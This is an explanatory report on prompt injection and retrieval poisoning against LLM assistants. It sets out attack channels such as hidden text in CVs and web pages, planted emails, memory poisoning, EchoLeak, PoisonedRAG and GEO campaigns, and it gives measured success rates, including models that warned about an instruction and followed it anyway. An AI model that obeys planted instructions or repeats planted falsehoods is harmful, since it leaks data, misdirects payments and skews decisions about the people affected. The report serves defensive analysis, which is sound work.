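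Preamble's researchers also published a paper on the flaw that September. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) followed in November and tested two kinds of attack on GPT-3. In *goal hijacking*, the user makes the model do a different task from the one the developer set, and in *prompt leaking*, the user makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs achieved both, so the attacks were within reach of what Perez and Ribeiro called "low-aptitude but ill-intentioned users". GPT-3 is now obsolete and current models resist far more of these attempts, but attackers still try both.

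### Why network controls find nothing to block

Suppose that an applicant logs in to the employer's careers site and types an injection into the chat window. The message passes through several checks:

1. The firewall sees an encrypted connection to the site's public address, like every other applicant's.
2. The login service verifies the password and opens a session for the right person.
3. The web server confirms that the request has the expected fields, length and character encoding.
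4. The application places the message in the context after the system prompt.

Every check works correctly. The chat window is there to accept free text, and the attack lies only in what the message means.

Filtering a surname field for SQL injection is easier than filtering prompts, because few surnames resemble database commands. A chat window accepts any sentence in any language. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers can get a message past a filter by changing its formatting, script, word boundaries or language while preserving its meaning. A filter based on meaning is usually another model, with some of the same weaknesses.

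A login still helps somewhat against this attack because it ties each message to an account. The employer can then limit how many attempts a person makes, investigate afterwards and close the account. These measures are most effective against an attacker who needs many tries.

Some attacks through chatbots also depend on ordinary security failures. Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, spent a few weekends testing companies' support chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties. In the clearest result, chatbots sent phishing emails to other people from the company's trusted address (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). Some of the systems had not properly checked who was making the request, so part of the fix was a conventional identity check.

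### The system prompt as a safeguard

A developer who worries about injection may add a rule to the system prompt, for example that the assistant must never discuss one applicant with another. Developers have also put passwords and internal details there, assuming users would not see them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

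The system prompt is a poor place for secrets because the model reads it in the same context as the user's message and can reproduce it in an answer. OWASP points out that even if the exact wording stays hidden, an attacker can work out many of the rules by sending messages and watching how the system responds.

The 2026 edition extends the advice to *hidden context*, which also includes developer instructions, policy information and the descriptions of tools that the application gives the model. According to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, written in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that users can discover all of this context, keep credentials out of it, and not rely on it as the only control over what someone may do. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page based on the new edition, rates a leak by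 its contents, from informational when the context holds nothing sensitive to critical when it holds working credentials.

OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 written in its system prompt. A customer who extracts the prompt learns the limit, but that is of little use if the bank's payment software enforces it. If only the prompt enforces the limit, the bank has a serious flaw that hiding the prompt more carefully would not fix.

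Unlike an access control, an instruction in the system prompt doesn't produce the same decision every time or leave a record that an auditor can check. The prompt can still set the assistant's tone and keep honest users on topic, but OWASP recommends running permission checks in deterministic software outside the model. Where tasks need different levels of access, it recommends separate agents, each with the least privilege its task requires. The employer could use one agent to talk to applicants and another to score them.

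### Whether users can harm only themselves

In some systems, direct injection hardly matters, because the person who misleads the model is also the person who reads its answer. Similarly, somebody who edits a web page in their own browser fools nobody else. A little notation shows which systems these are.

Let U be everything the user may already see or do with their own account, and A everything the assistant can see or do during the conversation. A successful injection can extend the user's reach by at most

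A \ U

which means whatever is in A but not in U. If this set is empty and nobody else relies on the assistant's output, the user can gain very little at anyone else's expense. Three versions of the hiring assistant give three different results.

**A CV helper with only the user's data.** The employer offers applicants a tool that comments on a draft CV. The tool reads the draft, the public job advertisement and a system prompt without secrets, and its comments go only to the applicant. An applicant who manipulates it into praising a weak CV gets worse advice, so the objection largely holds.

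An attack can still harm people other than the user. The employer pays for the computation, and OWASP warns that an attacker can trigger expensive processing at almost no cost to themselves, so the tool needs a spending limit. A screenshot of an offensive answer could embarrass the employer, as the Remoteli.io bot's posts might have embarrassed its owner. A jailbreak could also produce material that someone uses to harm people outside the conversation. The objection fails altogether if recruiters reuse the helper's rating to select candidates, because an applicant who inflates their rating can then take an interview place from someone else.

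**A status assistant with other people's data.** This version answers questions about an application's progress. It reads the applicant database through an account that can open every record, and the system prompt includes an instruction to discuss only the logged-in user's record. The set A \ U now includes every other applicant's references, contact details and interview notes. One successful injection can expose them, so the objection fails.

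The security firm Tenable demonstrated a failure of this kind in December 2025. Its researchers built a test travel agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product that lets employees build agents without programming. They filled it with dummy data and gave it strict rules about verifying customers' identities. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* reports that an injection still made the agent disclose several customers' records, including credit card information. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called this a jailbreak, but the injection bypassed rules set by the agent's builders.

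The employer can fix the status assistant without improving the model. Its software can pass the logged-in applicant's identity to the database, which then returns only that person's record. Someone may still get the model to request another applicant's notes, but the database won't return them.

**A booking assistant with the employer's authority.** Now suppose the assistant reads only the applicant's own record, but can change scores, book interviews and send email from the employer's address. The set A \ U contains actions that no applicant may take. An applicant who gets the assistant to raise their score or book them an interview harms the candidate who loses the place, and one who gets it to email strangers harms the recipients. Tenable's test agent gave away a trip at the operator's expense, and De Ceukelaire's phishing emails would have harmed people who had never used the chatbot.

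The assistant has to do things for applicants that they cannot do themselves, so passing on the applicant's identity is not enough. The developer also has to limit each action in code. For instance, the software could book interviews only for applicants a recruiter has invited, and send email only to the address in the applicant's file.

Demonstrations like Tenable's prove that this harm can happen, but they are little evidence of how often it does. OWASP's 2026 ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to incident records. Respan reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to defend against injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach public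 databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare, or if databases listed them under their consequences, such as leaked data.

### When the user pastes in somebody else's text

The discussion so far has assumed that the user wrote the whole message, but people constantly paste in job advertisements, emails and articles. In an example from OWASP's 2025 guidance on prompt injection, an employer puts an instruction in a job description to detect applications written with AI. An honest applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by using an LLM to improve their CV.

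If the applicant pasted the job description into the chat, existing definitions differ on whether the injection was indirect. Natanzi and Tang reserve *indirect* injection for content that the application's own logic, such as retrieval, adds to the prompt, so a paste does not qualify. In Respan's account of the OWASP definition, indirect injection involves content that the user neither wrote nor saw. The applicant did not write the job description but had probably read at least some of it. The attack is direct by the channel it came through, but the instructions that displaced the user's came from a third party and harmed the user.

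Software usually cannot tell the difference either, because pasted text arrives under the user's role tag. When a recruiter pastes an applicant's email into the hiring assistant and asks for a summary, the model receives the applicant's sentences as if the logged-in recruiter had written them. The set A \ U may be empty for the recruiter, who can open every application, but it contains the entire database for the applicant who wrote the email. A separate field for pasted material would let the software label it as someone else's, if recruiters remember to use the field.

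## Retrieved documents that carry instructions

In most indirect prompt injection, the system itself fetches the text while working for an honest user, and the model treats part of that text as a request. No person has chosen the text, as a recruiter does when pasting an applicant's email into the hiring assistant. The attacker is a third party who writes part of r, needs no account, and may never connect to the organisation's network.

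This also raises the attacker's possible gain. A stranger with a web page can see and do almost nothing in the employer's systems, so for them the set A \ U is nearly everything the assistant can reach.

### From the page to the action

Suppose an applicant adds an instruction for AI readers to their portfolio page, in text that a browser doesn't display. The attack then passes through several conventional controls:

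1. The applicant publishes the page on an ordinary hosting service. Nothing has reached the employer's firewall yet.
2. A recruiter logs in and asks for a score. The login service correctly identifies the recruiter.
3. The assistant requests the page. The firewall sees an approved server open an encrypted connection to a website, as it does for every applicant with a portfolio.
4. A malware scanner examines the download and finds no malicious program.
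5. The software extracts the text and adds it to the context, where the model treats the planted sentence as a request.
6. The model returns a higher score. The applicant database accepts it, because the assistant's account has permission to write scores.

*Notes from Underground*, an account of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, describes a PDF of an ordinary non-disclosure agreement with a hidden instruction to send out the reader's spreadsheets. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, reported no detections. That result is correct by the scanners' own standard, since the file contains nothing that a computer would execute. Proofpoint doubts that every agent would process text in that part of the file, but the scan would also have found nothing if the instruction had worked.

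Login records are also less useful here than against a malicious user. They tie the session to the recruiter, who did nothing wrong. To find the attacker, an investigator needs to know which documents the assistant read and who wrote them.

### The founding study

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack and studied it systematically in *Not what you've signed up for*. In their threat model, the attacker has no direct access to the application and needs almost no knowledge of the model, but can place text where the application is likely to retrieve it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Here, the attacker can instead publish a page and wait, send an email, or trick a user into pasting something. Possible harms include data theft, fraud, false summaries and loss of service.

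The researchers tested three kinds of system, including mock applications built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, and storing notes. They prepared all the content in advance, and the applications could not reach real systems. In one demonstration, an email assistant read a planted message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, so the text spread like a computer worm.

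The second system was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions in local test pages made it try to get the user to reveal their name, recommend deceptive links and misreport search results. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Planted code comments could influence its suggestions, but much less in larger programs.

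Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it didn't stop the model from following similar text in a retrieved web page. In most cases, the planted instruction continued to affect the model's responses for the rest of the conversation. Some instructions gave only a goal, such as persuading the user to reveal something, and the model generated its own approach.

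Greshake and colleagues concluded that letting a model process untrusted retrieved text is like running untrusted code, and found it hard to imagine a foolproof defence. They showed that attacks through retrieved text were possible, but did not measure how often they succeeded. They planted nothing on the public web, to avoid harming other users, so they did not test whether a real search would return an attacker's page. Many of their instructions worked on the first attempt, which suggests that the attack took little skill against the models of 2023.

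### Channels an outsider can write to

Web pages remain the easiest channel to study because anyone can scan them. Attackers can plant text in the visible page, in its metadata, or in the headers that the server sends before the page. Email is more direct because the attacker can choose the recipient, and calendar invitations work similarly. Proofpoint shows an invitation that entered the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it, where an assistant summarising the day's meetings would read it.

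Assistants receive shared documents through attachments and common folders. Programming agents read code repositories, including the comments and documentation in packages that strangers maintain. The organisation wants both kinds of material, and a colleague may have fetched it for a good reason long before the assistant reads it.

Tool descriptions and the results of tool calls are two further channels. Developers put a description of each tool in the context so that the model can call it, as Greshake and colleagues did in their mock applications. If an outside company supplies the tool, it may also write the description, and the company's text then enters the context even in sessions that never use the tool.

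The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports a case of the second kind from December. A developer was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent, and some of his ordinary queries returned text addressed to the agent. The text was a request for his login name, the computer's public address, the location of his code, and the agent's task and instructions, none of which was needed to answer the queries.

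The developer checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. A certificate verifies who sent a response but doesn't show whether an agent should obey it. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such text to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop. The developer supplied none of the data, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had.

### How memory makes one exposure last

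Some assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or a summary of earlier work. Let m_t be the notes that exist after session t. The output in that session is then

y_t ~ p(y | s, u_t, r_t, m_{t−1}; θ)

and the assistant may add part of what it has read or written to m_t. Without memory, a planted sentence in r₁ can affect only the first session. With memory, the assistant may copy the sentence into m₁, and it can then affect any later session that reads the notes. Taking down the original web page doesn't help, because the assistant has its own copy.

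Repeated reading also gives a weak attack more chances. If the model follows a stored instruction with probability p each time it reads it, the probability that it does so at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, this comes to 64% after 50 sessions. The calculation assumes independent sessions, which is only roughly true when the same model reads the same sentence each time.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the basic mechanism on their mock application. The model read a planted instruction and stored part of it. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation in its notes. It then resumed the planted behaviour, a harmless pirate accent. Researchers are still finding versions of the problem. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within about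 ten days in July.

Storage can also erase the record of where text came from. In the hiring assistant, a sentence from a portfolio page first arrives as tool output, which the software can label as untrusted. If the assistant copies the sentence into its notes on the application, the software retrieves it months later from the employer's own database. A recruiter who opens the file sees what looks like a colleague's note. To prevent this, the software has to store the source with each note and keep the untrusted label when it retrieves the note.

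### EchoLeak and a persuasive email

The best-known flaw of this kind in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using an organisation's internal data, including emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot send out anything in its context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral write in *EchoLeak* that the attack needed one email and no login, and got past several existing protections.

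Phishing usually requires the victim to follow a link, open a file or type a password. EchoLeak required none of these because Copilot retrieved and read the email for the user, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would have made no difference. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agents, attributes the flaw to Copilot's wide access to data combined with its inability to tell a user's request from retrieved text.

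Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. When the flaw became public in June, SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had installed the patch on its own servers, so customers didn't need to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also lists exploitation as "none". The severity score reflects what an attacker could have done with the flaw, not actual losses.

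Another case from 2025 shows that planted text need not look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside security researchers had reported to the company. It read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and listed several plausible tasks for the recipient. It also claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance system, which was really a destination the attacker had chosen. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new employee process.

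The figure applies to one email and one request, and the request suited the attack well because it included an instruction to check every relevant source. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials. It says that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that a separate check then looks for conversation data about to be sent to a third party.

The case still shows a weakness in filters that screen incoming text. OpenAI says that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The email's wording was normal for an office. To catch it, a filter would have needed to know that the compliance system did not exist and that nobody had authorised the assistant to use it.

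### What people plant on the web

Researchers' emails don't show how often other people try this. Three quantities determine the number of harmful events:

H = N · f · c

N is the number of times an AI system reads a planted instruction, f is the share of those readings in which the model follows the instruction, and c is the share of the followed instructions that cause harm. Scans of the web provide evidence about N, and laboratory tests estimate f. The factor c depends on what the instruction asks for and what the system is authorized to do.

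Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's snapshot in the public archive Common Crawl. They used software to find 3,963 known phrasings, and two reviewers then separated real instructions from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

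Many of these are attempts by site owners to control AI systems that read their pages. About 4,100 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,100 tried to detect AI visitors. Nearly 8,900 tried to disrupt the reader, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 1,500 promoted a product, source or reputation, and 13 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. (Some instructions fall into more than one group.)

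The scan found 48 instructions, across 40 pages, that promoted job candidates. Some application forms also carried instructions meant to expose applicants who use AI agents, so both employers and applicants are planting text.

At least 87% of the instructions were invisible to ordinary visitors. They also last, since about two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an instruction at that time.

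Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow the instructions people have planted. They took 100 of these instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models followed them in 4.2% of runs, and commercial closed models in 0.6%. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

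Models followed 3.9% of the instructions when software had converted the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they saw the original HTML. The HTML often shows that a passage is hidden, and conversion to plain text removes that clue. A hiring assistant that extracts only the words from a CV loses it too. However, some of the apparent resistance with HTML came from failed runs. A fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, typically because the page was too long for the model.

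These figures could be too high or too low. A search for known English phrasings misses disguised attacks, instructions in other languages, pages behind logins, text that a site shows only to AI agents, and emails like the one OpenAI describes. The number of planted pages also can't be used as N, because nobody counted how often an AI system visits them. The tests covered only summaries written by a model on its own, while a deployed agent has tools and additional safeguards.

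Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots with a similar method and found a similar mixture of pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI readers away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts for it, and a 32% rise from a small base may be only a few pages. Google saw few attempts at data theft, and those were unsophisticated. It found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

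### Evidence of criminal use

Some planted instructions are clearly part of frauds. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sold "military" glasses and contained hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 says attackers are now actively using indirect injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a deployed reviewer. It also rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker intended, so an attack rated "critical" may have achieved nothing.

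*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two further campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat it as the real one. Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. Two models accepted the impostor as legitimate, but only when they didn't have the genuine site as a trusted reference.

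Proofpoint reports that criminals also sell tools for producing emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, from about $150 a month. This shows that sellers expect demand, but not that buyers have succeeded, and Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental.

| Case outside the laboratory | What someone planted or sold | Result in tests | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
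| Web scan by Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 instructions, many of them defensive | Followed in 81 of 5,200 runs | Not measured |
| Advertising scam found by Unit 42 | Hidden text for an AI reviewer | None reported | No confirmed success |
| Payment scam found by Zscaler | Instructions to buy a false licence key | 4 of 26 models paid | No victims reported |
| Forum sales seen by Proofpoint | Tools that produce planted content | None reported | No victims reported |
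| Alibaba Cloud's error responses | Requests for data about the user and agent | None reported | No sign that an agent complied |

### Demonstrations and victims

Most of the alarming cases are researchers' demonstrations. Researchers found EchoLeak and reported the email that OpenAI describes. Proofpoint says research and speculation account for the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection, and Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims at only a handful in May. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, which makes these admissions more credible.

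Some widely reported attacks on agents are not injections. In one of the four July cases that Constantin describes, another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, because Claude's extension did not check whether the click was real. That is a conventional authentication flaw with a conventional fix, so counting it as evidence about planted text would exaggerate the problem of injection.

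The sceptic is right about confirmed harm, but researchers are not the only people who plant instructions. The scans show that website owners, scammers and a large cloud provider have all done so for their own purposes. Unit 42 also mentions earlier cases in CVs, and in academic papers whose authors wanted favourable reviews from AI.

Successful cases may also go unnoticed. If a hidden sentence wins an applicant an interview, the employer's records show a valid login, an ordinary download and a plausible score, and the candidate who lost the place has no reason to suspect anything. This explains missing reports of small manipulations better than missing reports of theft, because people notice when money disappears. If agents were often sending money to criminals, we would expect more than a handful of reported victims by now.

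Proofpoint suggests a simpler explanation, that criminals already succeed by deceiving people and have little reason to switch methods. Google expects this to change as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. The 32% rise it reported is consistent with this forecast but weak evidence for it.

The lack of victims is relevant to how much an organisation should spend on the problem. It is weaker evidence that the model will stop an attack, because EchoLeak worked against a commercial product with its protections in place. An employer setting up the hiring assistant should expect some applicants to plant requests for a high score, since people already do this. There is much less evidence that a stranger will use a CV to steal the applicant database, but the loss would be far greater.

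## Retrieved documents that carry false information

Suppose the employer finds a model that never obeys an instruction in a document. Hidden requests for a high score no longer work. An applicant then uploads a forged reference letter in which a former manager praises five years of excellent warehouse management. The letter contains no instructions. The assistant treats it as material to assess, as the developer intended, and raises the score.

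Unlike a planted instruction, a false statement leaves the model's task unchanged and alters the result. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore stop hidden requests but not a forged reference letter. CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, would not stop the letter either, because reading the references is part of the plan.

*Retrieval poisoning* means planting false or slanted documents where a system will retrieve them. These documents can also contain instructions, but they don't need to. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few errors. A document that only makes a false claim contains no instructions for such a detector to find.

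### How a system chooses documents

The assistant opens everything in an applicant's file, so the forged letter is certain to reach the model. But a company archive or the web is too large for the context window, so the software has to select a few passages. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).

In a common design, a small model called an encoder turns every text T in the collection into a list of numbers, and does the same with the question Q. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software scores each text by

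S(Q, T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and sim is a standard measure of similarity between two lists, such as the cosine of the angle between them. The k texts with the highest scores go into the context, where k might be five or ten.

The retrieval score measures whether a text is about the same subject as the question, not whether it is true. A report that a warehouse passed its safety inspection and a report that it failed would probably get similar scores.

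Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted text to work. The retriever has to select it, and the model has to give the false answer after reading it. In terms of probability,

P(influence) = P(selected) · P(accepted | selected)

If the retriever selects a planted page for 60% of the relevant questions, and the model bases its answer on the page in half of those cases, the page changes 30% of the answers. Getting a page retrieved can conflict with getting the model to use it. A text that only repeats the question is as similar to it as possible but contains no answer for the model to use, while a persuasive article on a subject nobody asks about is never retrieved.

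A planted document can also do harm without persuading the model, because the context has room for only a limited number of retrieved documents. If three of five retrieved documents are planted, the model has only two genuine ones to use, even if it rejects the planted ones. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this displacement of genuine documents separately from what the model does afterwards.

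### PoisonedRAG and later studies

*PoisonedRAG* assumes an attacker who can add a few texts to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but cannot read the existing texts or send questions to the model. In the harder of two versions, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. The researchers chose the questions and a false answer to each in advance, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?", and added five texts per question.

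In a test on a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the system gave the attacker's chosen false answer to 97% of the target questions, compared with less than 70% for each of five earlier attacks. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now obsolete. They found several defences insufficient, including paraphrasing and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability.

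Five planted texts can succeed in a collection of 2.7 million because nearly all the genuine texts are about something else and don't compete for a place in the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) observes that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The number of correct texts that answer a question therefore protects it much more than the size of the whole collection does.

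The attack also relied on knowing the target questions. A real attacker can guess some questions, such as which smartwatch to buy, but not how every user will phrase them. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) identifies this reliance on known questions as one of two gaps between published attacks and real systems. The other is that earlier experiments compared the question with every text, while large systems usually use a faster, approximate search. The paper's tests therefore include questions the attacker has not seen and collections of up to a million documents.

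Real systems also split long documents into passages, or *chunks*, before indexing them. Splitting can separate a planted document's false claim from the sentences meant to match a question. *Confundo* (2026) found that existing attacks worked only when the planted documents were short enough to escape splitting. Many systems also add a *reranker*, a second model that reads the selected passages and reorders them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) re-examines poisoning in systems with both steps, where a planted document can fail even after the first search finds it.

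These findings make the 97% a poor estimate for a system in use today. But they offer limited reassurance, because the failed attacks were designed for simpler systems. *Confundo* warns that a company testing its product with those attacks could gain false confidence, and presents a stronger attack that takes splitting into account. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) concludes that a reranker reduces the problem without solving it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) drops the requirement for a majority and studies attacks that plant a single document per question, across four models and four retrievers.

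Almost all of this research uses questions with short factual answers, so that software can check whether the attack worked. A score for a job application has no correct value to check against, and a forged reference might change it by a few points without the result looking like an error.

### Planted pages in AI search

Journalists have tried the same thing on public AI search products, with much simpler methods. The OECD incident database entry *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that a BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, published a blog post of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated as true. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google later updated its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, although the company says this only clarifies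 rules it already enforced.

In March 2026, China's state broadcaster showed a test with a nonexistent smart wristband, the Apollo-9, whose supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors. Reporters uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a commercial service that spreads such material online. Within hours, two widely used AI models recommended the wristband to people asking about wearable devices (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). Three days later, several platforms recommended it (China Media Project, 2026).

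The industry calls this *generative engine optimization*, by analogy with search engine optimization. Three-month subscriptions in China cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and one provider told the broadcaster it had served more than 200 clients in a year. China Media Project describes the broadcast as part of a state campaign about "AI poisoning" that has political aims, so the programme was not a neutral investigation. An industry insider staged the demonstration for the reporters, and it does not show how often such attempts fail.

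Alibaba replied that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a model can reason correctly from a dozen false reviews and still make a false recommendation.

In an earlier experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two research reports about it. At least one of the reports stated that the entire paper was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. The short delay suggests that the chatbots found the material by searching, though the experiment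 did not rule out that they learned it in training.

In all these tests, the researchers knew exactly what they had planted and when, so the tests are good evidence that planting can work. They provide little evidence of how often it works, because nobody counts the planted pages that chatbots ignored.

### The Pravda network and data voids

Evidence about a real campaign is harder to interpret. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In a report for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that the network deliberately targets chatbots rather than human readers. Critics and supporters of this idea call the alleged tactic *LLM grooming*, a term that covers both pages that chatbots find by searching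 and propaganda that reaches training sets.

NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots on 15 false narratives, using three styles of prompt for each, and got 450 responses. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of responses repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* reports that only 56 responses, about one in eight, linked directly to Pravda stories. Many of the responses that repeated a claim may therefore have drawn it from elsewhere.

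In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting against the chatbots some responses that flagged a claim as disinformation. They then ran their own audit, with 13 prompts and four chatbots that could search the web. Of 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

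The proposed explanation is the *data void*, a subject on which good sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot asked about an obscure allegation finds only the sites that made it. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from specific prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 from prompts that closely matched individual Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no citations.

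| Audit | Responses | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeated a false claim that Pravda sites had spread | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | The same 416 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), October 2025 | 300 from 4 chatbots | Cited any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |

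The ISD figures come from *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). Only two links in the study led to Pravda sites, which supports the sceptics about this network. Questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view led to Russian state-attributed sources 24% of the time, compared with 11% for neutral questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated users who wanted to produce disinformation, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 33.5% and 5%.

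Both sides have small samples. The 416 responses came from 13 prompts, each entered 32 times on a single day, so they measure how consistently the chatbots answer more than how they handle the range of possible questions. NewsGuard used only 15 narratives, and it sells data to AI companies for use in guardrails, so it benefits commercially from concern about the problem.

Grooming would also concentrate Pravda links on obscure questions if the propagandist deliberately wrote about neglected subjects. Alyukov and colleagues don't account for this when they reason that successful grooming would make the links appear across all kinds of prompt, though they acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose. Articles in Lawfare and Riddle accordingly treat grooming and data voids as compatible explanations, with propaganda working best where reliable sources are scarce.

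This fits the laboratory finding that planted texts succeed when they outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. A data void is a question that few or no correct texts answer, so planted texts can easily outnumber them. Data voids explain where false pages have an effect, while grooming is a claim about why somebody wrote them. A void is not always necessary, though. Plenty has been written about real wearable devices, and the models still recommended the Apollo-9, which was invented.

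NewsGuard has since moved towards the same explanation. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, using prompts typical of ordinary users. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. They repeated claims about Taiwan more often than claims about the West (35% versus 20%), which Lin and Blachez suggest is because international media report little of Taiwan's local news.

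### People, search engines and models

People believe false documents too. A human recruiter can trust a forged reference, and some scientists cited the bixonimania reports, apparently without reading them. Search engines have dealt with spam for decades. Google (2023) reported that its spam filter caught five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and that more than 99% of visits from its search results were free of spam. A chatbot that searches through such an engine gets some of that protection.

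A model can also challenge false claims. In a 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, six chatbots did so more often than four search engines when given 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The comparison somewhat favours chatbots, since a list of links does not normally include an assessment of the claims in a question. Still, the result is evidence that models do not simply repeat whatever they retrieve.

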